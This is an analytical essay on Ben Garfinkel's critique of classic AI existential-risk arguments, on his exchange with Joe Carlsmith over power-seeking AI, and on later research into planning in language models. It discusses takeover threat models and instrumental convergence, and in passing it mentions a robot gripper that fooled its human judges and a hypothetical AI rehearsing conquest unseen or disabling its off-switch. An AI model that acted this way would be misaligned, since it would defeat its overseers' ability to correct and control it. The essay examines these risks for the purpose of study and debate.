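# Ben Garfinkel on vague concepts in arguments for AI risk

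## The arguments Garfinkel examined and his general complaint

Ben Garfinkel is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how today's decisions could shape the effects of artificial intelligence. He was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and later became acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

From 2018 on, Garfinkel examined the case for existential risk from AI, the claim that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He found the published arguments incomplete. He thought much of the problem was that they relied heavily on words like "intelligence" and "goal", which nobody had defined precisely. He did not conclude that AI is safe, and he has encouraged work on the risk.

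He first set this out in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The fullest version is a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published on 9 July as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). Garfinkel said in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a forum thread where he took questions, that he had recorded it about a year earlier. He later wrote a review of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith made a draft public in April 2021, posted Garfinkel's comments that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and released the report as a preprint in June 2022.

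### The classic argument

The talk and the interview deal with what Garfinkel calls the classic arguments. These are the case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had made in earlier essays. The details vary, but Garfinkel found a standard disaster scenario running through them. With its usual supporting reasoning, it goes roughly like this:

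1. Over a short period, a single AI system becomes far more capable than any other system and any human.
2. Its designers give it a goal.
3. The goal is simple and leaves out most of what the designers care about.
4. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so the system sets about getting them.
5. By now the system is too capable for anyone to stop.

The standard illustration involves a paperclip factory. In Garfinkel's telling, the owner finds a superintelligent machine on the doorstep, with a slot for a goal, writes "maximize paperclip production" on a note and puts it in. The machine works out that the best way to do this is to take over the world's resources and turn them all into paperclips, and it does. It is following its instruction, not malfunctioning or acting out of malice.

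Garfinkel has three objections to the scenario. It assumes a sudden jump to human-level AI. It treats making a system capable and giving it goals as separate steps, although in machine learning, training shapes both together. It infers what real systems will do from what most possible systems would do.

In the interview, the jump is called "brain in a box". For years there are only narrow systems, and then one arrives that can do everything a person can, in a world otherwise much like the present one. The jump matters because, if progress is gradual instead, engineers meet weak versions of the failure before strong ones, and every system has near-equals. In a slide deck, *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Garfinkel set Bostrom's expectation of a jump beside the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who expects a fairly continuous change by analogy with earlier economic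 transitions. Garfinkel took neither side. He was also uncertain whether abilities would gather in one general agent or spread over many narrow services, as the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed. If they spread, no system would be an obvious candidate to behave like the paperclip machine.

Søren Elverlin thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often had not made the arguments Garfinkel criticises. In the summary of *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* (2020), an 80-minute video reply made for a reading group, he says that several of them appear in neither *Superintelligence* nor the "Foom debate", a 2008 exchange of blog posts in which Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over whether one AI project could improve its system fast enough to outpace everyone else. Elverlin also remarked, fairly, that a long interview is a poor format for close criticism of texts.

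Elverlin has a point about the sudden jump, since Bostrom's book contains little argument that human-level AI will arrive abruptly. In his chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion, Bostrom distinguishes the period from now to human-level AI from the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and he argues for speed only in the second. He says the first could be long. He does add that if one missing insight is holding the field back, its discovery might take a system from below human level to far above it in a single leap, but he offers this as a possibility.

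Elverlin corrects what Garfinkel attributes to Bostrom in this example, but the correction weakens Garfinkel's complaint less than it first appears to. His complaint is that the classic scenario *assumes* a jump, and an author can assume something without arguing for it. Bostrom then analyses a world in which one project pulls away and gains a decisive advantage. If AI systems just short of human level had already spread through the economy and the armed forces, the race would start from a very different place. The reader would want to know why one project still pulls away, and Elverlin's correction doesn't explain that.

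### Slippery terms

In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel complained of "fuzzy, abstract concepts like optimization power or general intelligence or goals" and of toy thought experiments such as the paperclip machine. He granted that both have some force as evidence but objected that nobody could tell how much.

The same chapter of *Superintelligence* contains an example of what worried Garfinkel. Bostrom proposes that a system's intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (D) divided by "recalcitrance" (R), or dI/dt = D/R. Optimization power is the design effort, weighted for quality, that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system comes to do most of its own design work, so that D = cI for some constant c, while R stays fixed, then I grows exponentially, and this growth is the intelligence explosion.

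Intelligence, the I in the formula, has no agreed unit. If we measure the same machine over the same years by J = log I, J rises in a straight line, by c/R every year. The formula doesn't specify which scale to use, so "explosive" here partly describes a choice of scale. "Optimisation power" is ambiguous too. Yudkowsky had already used the phrase to mean a system's ability to steer the world into a small set of preferred outcomes, and a reader of both authors can easily take a conclusion about one meaning and apply it to the other.

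A defender of the argument could instead ask how many months would pass between the first system that matches good human researchers and the first that could overpower a state. That question is clear, and a short gap would be frightening whatever scale we used, but we can't work out the length of the gap from the formula.

Garfinkel said in the 2020 interview that flaws in arguments of this kind are hard to state, and he compared the situation to Zeno's paradox. According to the paradox, a walker crossing a room must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Nobody can finish an endless series of tasks, so nobody can ever cross a room. People could always see that something was wrong with this reasoning, but to explain the mistake clearly they needed mathematics that came much later, in particular a precise account of how infinitely many terms can have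 a finite sum (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1). Someone who distrusts an argument made of loose terms may likewise be right well before they can identify the faulty step.

The comparison has an important limit. Everyone knows independently of the argument that people can cross rooms, but nobody has comparable knowledge that advanced AI will turn out well, so there is no independent check to show that the argument for AI risk must contain an error. Calling its terms vague is also not enough, since a sceptic can say that about any argument. The critic has to show where the argument depends on the vagueness, as with the unit of intelligence above.

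Garfinkel also compares the arguments to a mathematical proof with gaps, which shows how limited his complaint is. A gap means that the proof does not establish the theorem, but the theorem may still be true, and somebody may yet fill the gap. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, had a serious gap in 1993, which he repaired the next year. Garfinkel has since said that he accepts the traditional theses about goals and power as stated, but he rejects the step from those theses to a high level of risk.

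Garfinkel's talk lists further worries about the literature: it was tiny, it had attracted almost no careful written criticism, most of it came before the rise of deep learning, and many AI researchers who encountered a summary of it were unpersuaded. He also reminded the audience that he was not a technical researcher. He nonetheless told them that work on AI safety and governance stood "head and shoulders above most areas" they might choose, because it offered plausible routes to lasting impact and perhaps fewer than a hundred people were doing it with the long term in view. In the 2020 question thread, he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling but still rated AI safety a high priority.

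In the talk, Garfinkel also asked his audience to watch for "justification drift", where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for the interest keep changing. This could be a sign of motivated reasoning, or it could mean that people are repairing faulty arguments for the same conclusion.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is the most careful attempt Garfinkel reviewed to repair the early arguments. Carlsmith writes in the introduction that he aims to answer objections raised since the early work, including Garfinkel's, and to avoid relying on the idea that an AI system maximises a utility function. He still regards the result as a version of the "core argument" that has driven concern all along.

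The report concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These have *advanced* capabilities (they outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, engineering or political strategy), engage in *agentic* planning, and have *strategic* awareness (they accurately understand what gaining power would bring). None of the argument's premises requires a sudden jump in capabilities. Even if early failures are small, people may fix them in ways that do little to make the next generation of systems safer, and a system that can predict what would alarm its designers has a reason to avoid doing it. The brain-in-a-box objection is therefore much weaker against this version of the argument.

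Garfinkel wrote his review as answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that solicited the reviews. He called the report "much clearer than almost all other writing" on the subject, but still found some of its concepts fuzzier than he would have liked. He thought some vagueness was unavoidable because the systems do not exist yet.

Garfinkel found even the phrase "an AI system" problematic. Carlsmith's definition includes engineering, which people mostly don't do individually. Thousands of people with different skills, using a lot of software, developed the International Space Station. If AI takes over work like that, a loose network of models may be what "fully automates" it, and it would then be useful to compare the network to an institution and its structure. Garfinkel was more optimistic about such a world, where keeping humans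 in the loop at the points where the models interact would look more promising. Carlsmith agreed that the abstraction might mislead. He replied that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicts its behaviour as if it were a very big human will often be wrong. He added that a modular system could have parts that are opaque and also be hard to control as a whole.

The form also asked for probabilities, with each premise conditional on the ones before it. The short wording of the last four premises follows *What power seeking theorems do not show* by the philosopher David Thorstad, who was also a reviewer.

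| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | By 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 30% |
| 2. Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 15% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 50% |
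| 5. Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 30% |
| 6. Catastrophe | This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
| **All six** | | **about 5%** | **0.4%** |

The bottom row comes from multiplying down each column:

- Carlsmith: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051
- Garfinkel: 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.75 ≈ 0.004

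Carlsmith's result is nearly thirteen times Garfinkel's. Timelines accounts for a factor of 2.2 and Alignment difficulty for a factor of 2.7, or 5.8 combined. The three smaller disagreements, over High-impact failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, together account for the remaining factor of 2.2. If Garfinkel had used Carlsmith's figures for Timelines and Alignment difficulty and his own for everything else, his result would have been about 2.3 per cent.

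Of those two large disagreements, the one about Alignment difficulty reflects Garfinkel's complaint about vague concepts. He found that part of the report the least convincing, and his objections concern what "objectives" are and whether faulty ones lead to power-seeking. Timelines is mostly a forecast about the pace of technology, and someone could share his view of it while finding every concept in the report clear. Vagueness also affected his view of Disempowerment, where he found it hard to assign a probability to the report's central hypothesis because he was unsure which outcomes would count.

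It is unclear how much weight the products deserve, since the form asked only for a loose sense of where each reviewer stood. Two other reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone splits a claim into enough steps and gives each one moderate odds, the product will be small whatever the claim is, especially if they forget how much the earlier steps would change the odds of the later ones. Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65 per cent and Soares above 77 per cent, while Thorstad put it at 0.00002 per cent. Some routes to catastrophe also break one of the premises, so Carlsmith treated his 5 per cent as a lower bound and would have raised it by a couple of percentage points, according to the AI researcher Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter.

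### Where the two have moved since

These estimates date from 2021, and by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his to more than 10 per cent. He has since written a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. Despite his higher estimate, he does not accept the most pessimistic version of the case, and one of the essays, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

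Garfinkel's change of view is harder to quantify. In the 2018 talk he doubted that a technology's importance gives anyone leverage over it, and asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make the industrial revolution go well in some lasting, foreseeable way. He returned to the question in 2023, in Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, a podcast interview from the GPT-4 period. He still thought that people could have done little to steer the industrial revolution, or the rise of farming before it, because competition rewarded whoever adopted the new methods. He was not much reassured by international agreements either, since an agreement to forgo something advantageous has to hold more or less forever. But he now singled out AI systems getting out of control as the risk that made him feel most strongly that the present differs from those earlier cases. Neither revolution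 carried the threat of an acute catastrophe from a safety failure, and whether such a catastrophe happens may depend on what people do beforehand. The reading he recommended with the episode includes Carlsmith's report.

None of that contradicts a low estimate, since it concerns where effort could make a difference. Of his figures, the 30 per cent for Timelines has aged worst, given how quickly AI has advanced since 2021. But even raising it to 100 per cent, with the rest of his column unchanged, gives a product of only 1.35 per cent. Faster progress might also raise some of the other figures by leaving less time to get alignment right, but that would need a separate argument, and anyone making it would face the question of what an AI system's objectives are.

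## Goals, objectives and planning

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Garfinkel used an everyday definition of a goal. A system pursues a goal if common sense best explains its behaviour as an attempt to accomplish some task. A chess engine qualifies because its moves are hard to make sense of without supposing that it is trying to win. A thermostat is a weaker case, because although "it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts what it will do, a description of the switch inside does too.

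Carlsmith's notion of an agentic planner is narrower. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he excludes thermostats, bottle caps and forest fires because they do nothing close to using a model of the world to bring about their effects. He includes AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, and is unsure about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

### Building goals and capabilities together

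In the paperclip story, the machine is complete before anyone gives it a goal, but a thermostat can't be separated from its goal in this way. If we take away its tendency to hold a temperature, we are left with a box of parts, and it would be odd to call that a highly capable thermostat without a goal.

A chess engine fits the story better. In older engines, programmers wrote one piece of code to look ahead through possible moves and another to score the resulting positions. If they reversed the scores, the same search would look for moves that lose. Newer engines learn to judge positions by playing huge numbers of games, with a reward for winning. Most of what they learn applies to games in which both sides play to win, so engineers who wanted an engine that was very good at losing would have to repeat much of the training.

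The house-cleaning robot is the example closest to the systems people worry about. Suppose its engineers reward it for reducing the dust its sensors detect, and it knocks over vases and throws out letters to get at the dust. On Garfinkel's account, they have built a bad cleaner that nobody will buy, rather than a superb cleaner with the wrong goal. Improving the robot's capabilities therefore includes work on its goals. The engineers need a better way to convey what people care about in a house, and they might do this by having people rate what the robot does.

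Garfinkel's argument is consistent with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. This is because the thesis is about which combinations are possible, while Garfinkel is asking which ones engineers are likely to produce.

His answer changes the classic arguments' picture of a deadline, in which capabilities advance on their own schedule and safety researchers must find the right goals before the first very powerful system arrives. If engineers can't get a useful system without conveying roughly what they want, a failure to convey it will often show up as a product that doesn't work yet. The companies building these systems also have a commercial reason to solve the problem.

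Garfinkel himself gave a counterexample. An AI system that designs cities might produce plans that look excellent to the people judging them but have faults that become clear only after residents have lived there for years. Training on the judges' approval teaches the system to produce plans that look good, and a city may well build one. The robot's owner, by contrast, sees it break the vase. So the argument from entanglement works best for tasks where people can quickly see a bad result. Several of the tasks in Carlsmith's definition of advanced capabilities, such as political strategy and scientific research, look more like city planning than housework.

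The way companies now make language models also weakens the argument somewhat. They first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it more briefly to act as an assistant. The same pretrained model could instead be trained to tutor students or to write scam emails. This two-stage process resembles the slot in the paperclip machine more than the house-cleaning robot does, although the second stage still builds on what the model has learned about how people talk and what they want.

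### Obeying a sentence to the letter

Garfinkel had a related objection to thought experiments in which an AI system follows an English instruction too literally, with disastrous results. Somebody has to train a system to act on English sentences, and the obvious training data are records of how people respond to such requests, or people's feedback on how the system responds. Both favour the common-sense reading, so a system that took instructions literally would have to follow a rule that its training never rewarded. A factory worker who is told to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't dismantle the town for its metal, and a human rater would give a very low score to a plan for doing so.

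In Bostrom's version of the thought experiment, the machine may fully understand what its designers meant and still not act on it, because its goal is whatever they actually installed. This answers the objection that the story requires a superintelligence too stupid to understand a simple request. But the thought experiment alone doesn't explain why training that rewards sensible responses would install the literal goal.

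### The couch potato and the rockets

Carlsmith's report doesn't rely on literal commands, so Garfinkel turned to the word "objectives" in his review for Open Philanthropy. He took the word to mean the criteria a system uses to evaluate possible actions, given predictions of their consequences. He didn't think he was disagreeing with any explicit claim in the report, but he worried that the word leads readers to imagine agents that are "activist, single-minded, non-parochial", when the definition covers many others.

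Garfinkel offered the example of a couch potato who mostly stays at home playing video games, runs errands, sees friends now and then and works a little on a few skills. This person plans when they consider going to the gym and decide to stay in. They also have strategic awareness, because they know what money and influence could do for them. Yet they seek very little power.

An engineer who wants a system to behave like a couch potato might think of the job as choosing its objectives, each of which the system will pursue with extreme force. Garfinkel compared this to strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object so that it hardly moves. If one rocket is slightly out of place, the object flies off. The task sounds hopeless, but he doubted that anything similar keeps real couch potatoes on the sofa. They aren't held there by low intelligence, a total disregard for the future or an objective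 of having little impact on the world, and they can think about more ambitious actions. It also isn't obvious that a small change in their tastes would make them grab for power. Garfinkel preferred to talk about a system's behaviour and the processes of learning and planning that shape it.

Carlsmith replied that couch potatoes do have objectives, such as eating snacks, watching good films and avoiding taxes. If offered a billion dollars for a few jumping jacks, they will generally do them. He wondered what else they would do if other kinds of power became that easy to get. He also thought the example too easy, because the difficult task is to build something as unthreatening as a couch potato that also far outperforms people at science, strategy and persuasion.

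These two replies fit together better than Carlsmith made explicit. Great ability makes things easier, so a superhuman couch potato might gain many kinds of power with about as little effort as a few jumping jacks. But the bribe is a harmless way to get rich, so taking it shows that the couch potato likes money but doesn't show whether they would rob someone for it. Carlsmith conceded that excellent scientists and engineers can be quite like couch potatoes, which makes it easier to imagine a system with more scientific ability and no more interest in power.

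He also conceded that confusion about "pursuing objectives" was one of the most likely ways his abstractions might mislead. The report contains a similar warning about "muddyness" in this area. He kept the concept because describing behaviour alone can lose predictive value. For example, a chess engine's past moves are little help in predicting what it will do in a new position, but if we know it is trying to win, we can predict that it won't give its queen away for nothing.

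*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses a loose standard for planning. A system counts as a planner if its behaviour is close enough to planning for the same predictions to work. It needs no explicit formula for its objectives, which may be complicated or vary with circumstances. This makes the concept easier to apply, but a system can meet the standard without pushing any objective to an extreme, so predictions of such extreme behaviour need a separate argument.

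Reading Garfinkel's comments, Carlsmith noticed how much the vocabulary affected his intuitions. When he thought about policies (mappings from what systems observe to what they do), world conquest seemed like one peculiar behaviour among many, with no special reason to expect it, but power-seeking seemed more like a default when he thought about objectives. Both descriptions can apply to the same system, so at least one set of intuitions must be unreliable.

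### Two meanings of planning

Garfinkel and Carlsmith also meant different things by "planning". In Garfinkel's account, loosely based on Richard Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning, a system can improve its policy by trying things in the real world and adjusting, or by using a simulation to predict how different policies would do. He calls the process planning when the simulation is in some sense internal to the system. AlphaGo plans when it works through possible sequences of moves. Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, practised on a Rubik's cube in a separate simulator, which people usually call learning. Garfinkel said there was no firm line between planning and learning.

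On this account, no type of behaviour requires planning, because enough real experience could produce the same policy. A chess program will learn to protect its queen if it plays enough games. Planning lets a system manage with less experience, but it may also hide what the system is learning to do. Garfinkel imagined a Bond villain who had to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bicycle, by trying and failing. Somebody would notice early on, whereas a system that rehearsed inside a simulation its developers couldn't read might get much further before anyone did.

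Carlsmith describes planning as a way to decide what to do in a particular case. The system models the effects of possible actions and chooses between them based on its objectives, whether or not its overall policy changes. His standard examples are human, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. He thought some tasks practically require planning, such as building a working car in a limited time from the unfamiliar materials of a new planet. He added that a system could learn *how to plan* from trial and error alone, and then plan things that nobody had ever rewarded.

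Garfinkel and Carlsmith differed most sharply over whether a feedforward network with frozen weights could plan. Such a network passes its input through its layers once, without loops, and the numbers set by training no longer change. Garfinkel wrote in the Open Philanthropy form that he couldn't see how it could plan, however large it was. Carlsmith thought it could simulate the results of several actions within its layers and pick one.

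Garfinkel proposed testing for planning by checking whether a system can improve at some tasks without learning from real experience. For example, someone with a list of errands will find a better route if they have time to think first, even though they gain no new experience of the streets. He thought a simple network would fail this test, but one with recurrence, where the state at one step feeds into the next, might pass. A model that did dramatically better with more "time to think" would be evidence of planning.

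### What researchers have found since

That evidence now exists. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, without changing their weights. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) includes results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose thinking mode users can turn on or off. With thinking on, the model solved 52 per cent of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 16 per cent with thinking off. On an easier set of 500 mathematics problems, the scores were 92.8 and 51.6 per cent.

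More thinking doesn't always help. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) tested one model on a benchmark of questions about images and text. The model scored 68.9 per cent with no thinking, but only 61.6 per cent when its output was limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and 76.0 per cent when the limit was about 16,000. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers kept models from finishing by repeatedly adding the word "Wait", and accuracy fell as they forced the reasoning to run longer. People can overthink too, and the test only requires that some extra time help.

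These results are relevant to Garfinkel's definition and meet the condition he set. They don't refute his doubt about feedforward networks, because although a language model produces each token in a single forward pass, that token then becomes part of its input, and this loop serves the same function as the recurrence he had allowed for. The scores also don't show whether a model plans in Carlsmith's sense, since someone can solve an equation step by step without modelling the effects of any action.

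Tests of planning are more useful for that. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models newly written puzzles based on an international planning competition and used a program to check whether each proposed plan worked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. GPT-3.5, a much older model, solved none. When Corrêa replaced the meaningful names in the puzzles with meaningless ones, Gemini did worse but still competed with the best conventional programs. To succeed, a model has to get the effects of actions right, which is a large part of what Carlsmith means. But his definition also requires that a system generate plans in order to choose actions that promote its own objectives.

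In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a different planned word, in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

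This finding is relevant to Carlsmith's definition because the model selects an ending and then chooses words that lead to it, all while its weights stay fixed. It is also some evidence against Garfinkel's doubt, since the candidate words appear before the model has written anything it could read back. Still, choosing a rhyme in advance falls far short of simulating the results of several actions and comparing them.

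Later work suggests that models' ability to plan ahead is patchy. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both caused it to produce that word and shaped the words before it. They found simple cases in Qwen-3 models, such as a model choosing "an" over "a" because it was about to write "accountant". Among the five sizes whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. In couplets, they could often switch the rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so the models did little to prepare for the rhyme they were aiming at.

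Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the information a model stores from the information it uses. They copied the internal state at the line break from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though a simple classifier could detect information about the coming rhyme at the same position. Those two models still relied on the last word of the first line.

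*What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. Part of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "planning". *What's the plan?* counts a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line as planning ahead, while Ma and Rui looked for a representation that had moved to the line break and was steering the text from there. All these models are also small compared with the leading systems of 2026. Because Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, negative results from these models are weak evidence about the largest ones.

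### Whether a network of models has objectives

Each of these experiments concerns a single model, but Carlsmith's definition also allows a planner to consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans on its own. A fully automated corporation might be one. By his predictive standard, it has objectives if assuming that it does lets us predict what it will do, but there may be no component containing those objectives that engineers could retrain. Garfinkel pointed out in the Open Philanthropy review that serious misalignment in such a network might come from how people connected the models and have little to do with how they trained each one. He suggested that the report concentrate on fairly unified systems and perhaps define APS systems to exclude a loose network of thousands of models. Carlsmith hesitated because he didn't want readers to conclude that modularity removes the problem.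 A single neural network may also turn out to have specialised parts, and he thought this would matter only if it helped people understand or control the system. He did see some promise in giving each module only limited or short-term tasks and getting the planning from their combination, which would mean fewer alignment problems in the individual modules.

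## Instrumental convergence: from possible systems to the ones people build

An AI system could have objectives and plan for them without ever trying to gain power over anyone. The classic arguments close this gap with a claim called instrumental convergence, that some steps, such as getting resources and staying switched on, help with almost any goal. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel took the inference to run roughly like this:

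1. Most possible goals, if a system pursues them effectively enough, call for harmful acts.
2. People will eventually build systems that pursue some goal very effectively.
3. So those systems will probably do harm.

Garfinkel objected to inferring the conclusion from the premises, because the first premise is about the share of *possible* goals that have a certain property, while the conclusion is about the goals that real systems will have. That share would be a good guide to real systems' goals only if engineers picked goals more or less at random.

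His example was the windows of an aeroplane. If there are 100 windows, each either open or shut, there are about a million trillion trillion possible arrangements, and all but one leave at least one window open. An open window at cruising altitude would be a disaster, but nobody concludes that the next flight will probably have one, because engineers choose the arrangement and want the windows shut.

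The example shows that the inference fails as it stands, but not that AI developers can check their systems as easily as aircraft engineers can see whether a window is shut. A defender of the classic argument could try to show that training often fails to produce the system developers intended, and that these failures tend to produce systems that seek power. That would be the kind of argument Garfinkel was asking for, because it would be about how people make AI systems.

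A questioner named Elliot offered another argument in the 2020 thread. A system willing to amass power and kill for its goals is more powerful than one that isn't, so if many groups are racing, the first to build such a system may have a huge advantage. Competition does give developers a reason to take risks, but a developer has nothing to gain from a system that takes power for itself rather than on the developer's behalf.

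Garfinkel agreed in the thread that the thesis also applies to modern reinforcement learning, where training rewards a system for good results, but thought it "at most weakly suggests existential doom". He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1 to 1 per cent.

### The robot and the fire exits

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel distinguished two claims that are both called instrumental convergence. The first, which he believes, is the conceptual claim that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best course of action includes harmful ways of gaining power. Carlsmith's report relies on the second, an empirical claim that if an APS system misbehaves on some inputs because of its objectives, it will very probably also seek power on some inputs. Garfinkel didn't see why that would be true.

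He imagined a robot that people train with a lot of feedback to try to make it never harm anyone and never use a door marked "FIRE EXIT". They punish anything even vaguely violent, and the robot comes to rate violent plans very badly. But the training building has only one fire exit, so the robot learns to avoid that particular door. In a new building, it remains peaceful but sometimes walks through fire exits.

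This robot is misaligned, because the way it rates actions leads it to do something its designers didn't want. But it doesn't seek power. It gives violence a low rating, even though it may fully understand what violence could achieve.

Carlsmith found the example useful. He replied that the robot's fault is a missing constraint, and that power-seeking seems more closely tied to objectives about outcomes. Money, computers and time would help a system cure a disease, but a system that gives too little weight to "stay out of fire exits" doesn't need them to go through the door. His report had deliberately covered both sorts of objective, and he agreed that the area needed more clarity.

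The imagined robot shows how broad the claim is, although a single example can't refute a claim about what will "very probably" happen. Almost any complex system will have some small fault in its objectives. If every such fault counts as misalignment, the empirical version predicts that nearly every APS system people build will seek power on some inputs. If only serious faults count, the prediction is more believable, but someone must then show that serious faults are likely.

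Garfinkel preferred to ask directly how likely an APS system is to be PS-misaligned, and Carlsmith thought this might well be better. Developers might concentrate on removing the tendency to seek power and tolerate other imperfections, whereas the traditional argument holds that objectives must be exactly right and that this is hard to achieve.

### A car that keeps its engine off

Garfinkel's next example was a toy car that begins by either turning its engine on or leaving it off. If the engine is on, the car then chooses how much to speed up or slow down at each of several steps. He gave no numbers, so suppose there are six steps with five choices at each. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 trajectories with the engine on, and one with it off. If we rank all 15,626 at random, the "off" trajectory comes first about once in 15,626 tries, so turning the engine on is highly convergent.

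Suppose people want the engine off and penalize the car whenever it turns the engine on. The car has only two opening moves to compare, so a few penalties are enough to teach it to leave the engine off, without it learning anything about the thousands of ways to drive. If engineers make the speed control finer, with 50 choices at each step, the number of engine-on trajectories rises a millionfold to about 15.6 billion, but training the car to keep its engine off is exactly as easy as before.

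Garfinkel called this essentially the simplest case imaginable and acknowledged that convergence might matter a lot in harder cases. The car doesn't plan, and the feedback concerns the exact act people want to prevent.

It also matters that nobody wants the car to do anything. If its owners wanted it to deliver a parcel, they would have to reward some trajectories with the engine on, and then teach it which ones were acceptable. Carlsmith similarly argued that people will want AI systems to do some things that resemble power-seeking, such as surviving and learning useful information, so trainers can't simply punish all such behavior.

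### How training might still produce power-seeking

A system may generalise badly from its feedback. Suppose trainers punish a robot for approaching doors marked "EXIT", but every sign in the training building is green. The robot may still walk through a door with a red sign. Harmful ways of gaining power are far more varied than exit signs, and trainers can give feedback only on the few that a system tries.

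Garfinkel accepted that systems make such mistakes but doubted that the mistakes could be large enough to lead one to conquer the world. If trainers consistently punished every form of coercion, that would take an enormous failure of generalisation. He added that only a tiny fraction of possible policies lead to successful conquest, so random errors in training are unlikely to produce one. Something would have to push the system strongly towards such a policy.

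This argument also counts possibilities, and the result depends on what we count. Successful conquest is very rare among possible policies, but harmful power-seeking is the best course for nearly all objectives, as Garfinkel accepts. He can consistently reply that neither count predicts what training will produce, and that anyone who expects power-seeking has to explain what would push a system towards it. Carlsmith thinks planning could do this. A system that ends up with a somewhat wrong aim could work out that power would serve it, so it wouldn't have to hit on power-seeking by chance.

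The other possibility is that people reward bad behaviour by mistake. Carlsmith's report describes a robotic gripper that learned to look as if it was grasping an object, because the human judges couldn't tell the difference. Garfinkel thought it a stretch to go from such mistakes to catastrophe, because many policies fall between a harmless personal assistant and a competent conqueror, including clumsy attempts at conquest and minor acts of violence or manipulation. The judges would have to reward worse and worse behaviour over a long period.

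He was less confident about systems that plan, since they could try out the intermediate policies without a judge seeing them. He had "some sympathy" for the idea that planning would substantially increase the risk, but felt confused about how to assess it.

### What evolution rewarded

Carlsmith's report uses human evolution as a warning. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people don't plan with that aim. For example, someone deciding whether to move abroad rarely asks how the move will affect the spread of their genes.

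Garfinkel found this mildly reassuring. He argued that if evolution had inevitably given people a single-minded drive to spread their genes, that might suggest developers would have little freedom to shape an AI system's objectives. Carlsmith didn't follow the reasoning, and his reply is convincing. The analogy is meant to show that selecting for something needn't produce a creature that aims at it, just as most men don't donate sperm at every opportunity. If selection reliably produced the matching aim, developers could select for what they want.

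Garfinkel's argument about violence was stronger. People's readiness to seize power is weak evidence about AI systems, because evolution often rewarded it. He recalled that high-end estimates of historical violence imply that the average person who passed on their genes committed about 0.25 murders. Developers, by contrast, would virtually never reward a system for murder, and they could regularly reward it for letting someone switch it off.

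Evolution also sometimes selected against violence, which could lead to revenge or exile, and this mixed feedback was enough to make people rule out some acts almost entirely. Most people would refuse to kill an acquaintance with their bare hands to achieve a cherished aim, without weighing the benefits. Garfinkel found it easy to imagine an AI system reacting the same way to the idea of disabling its own off-switch.

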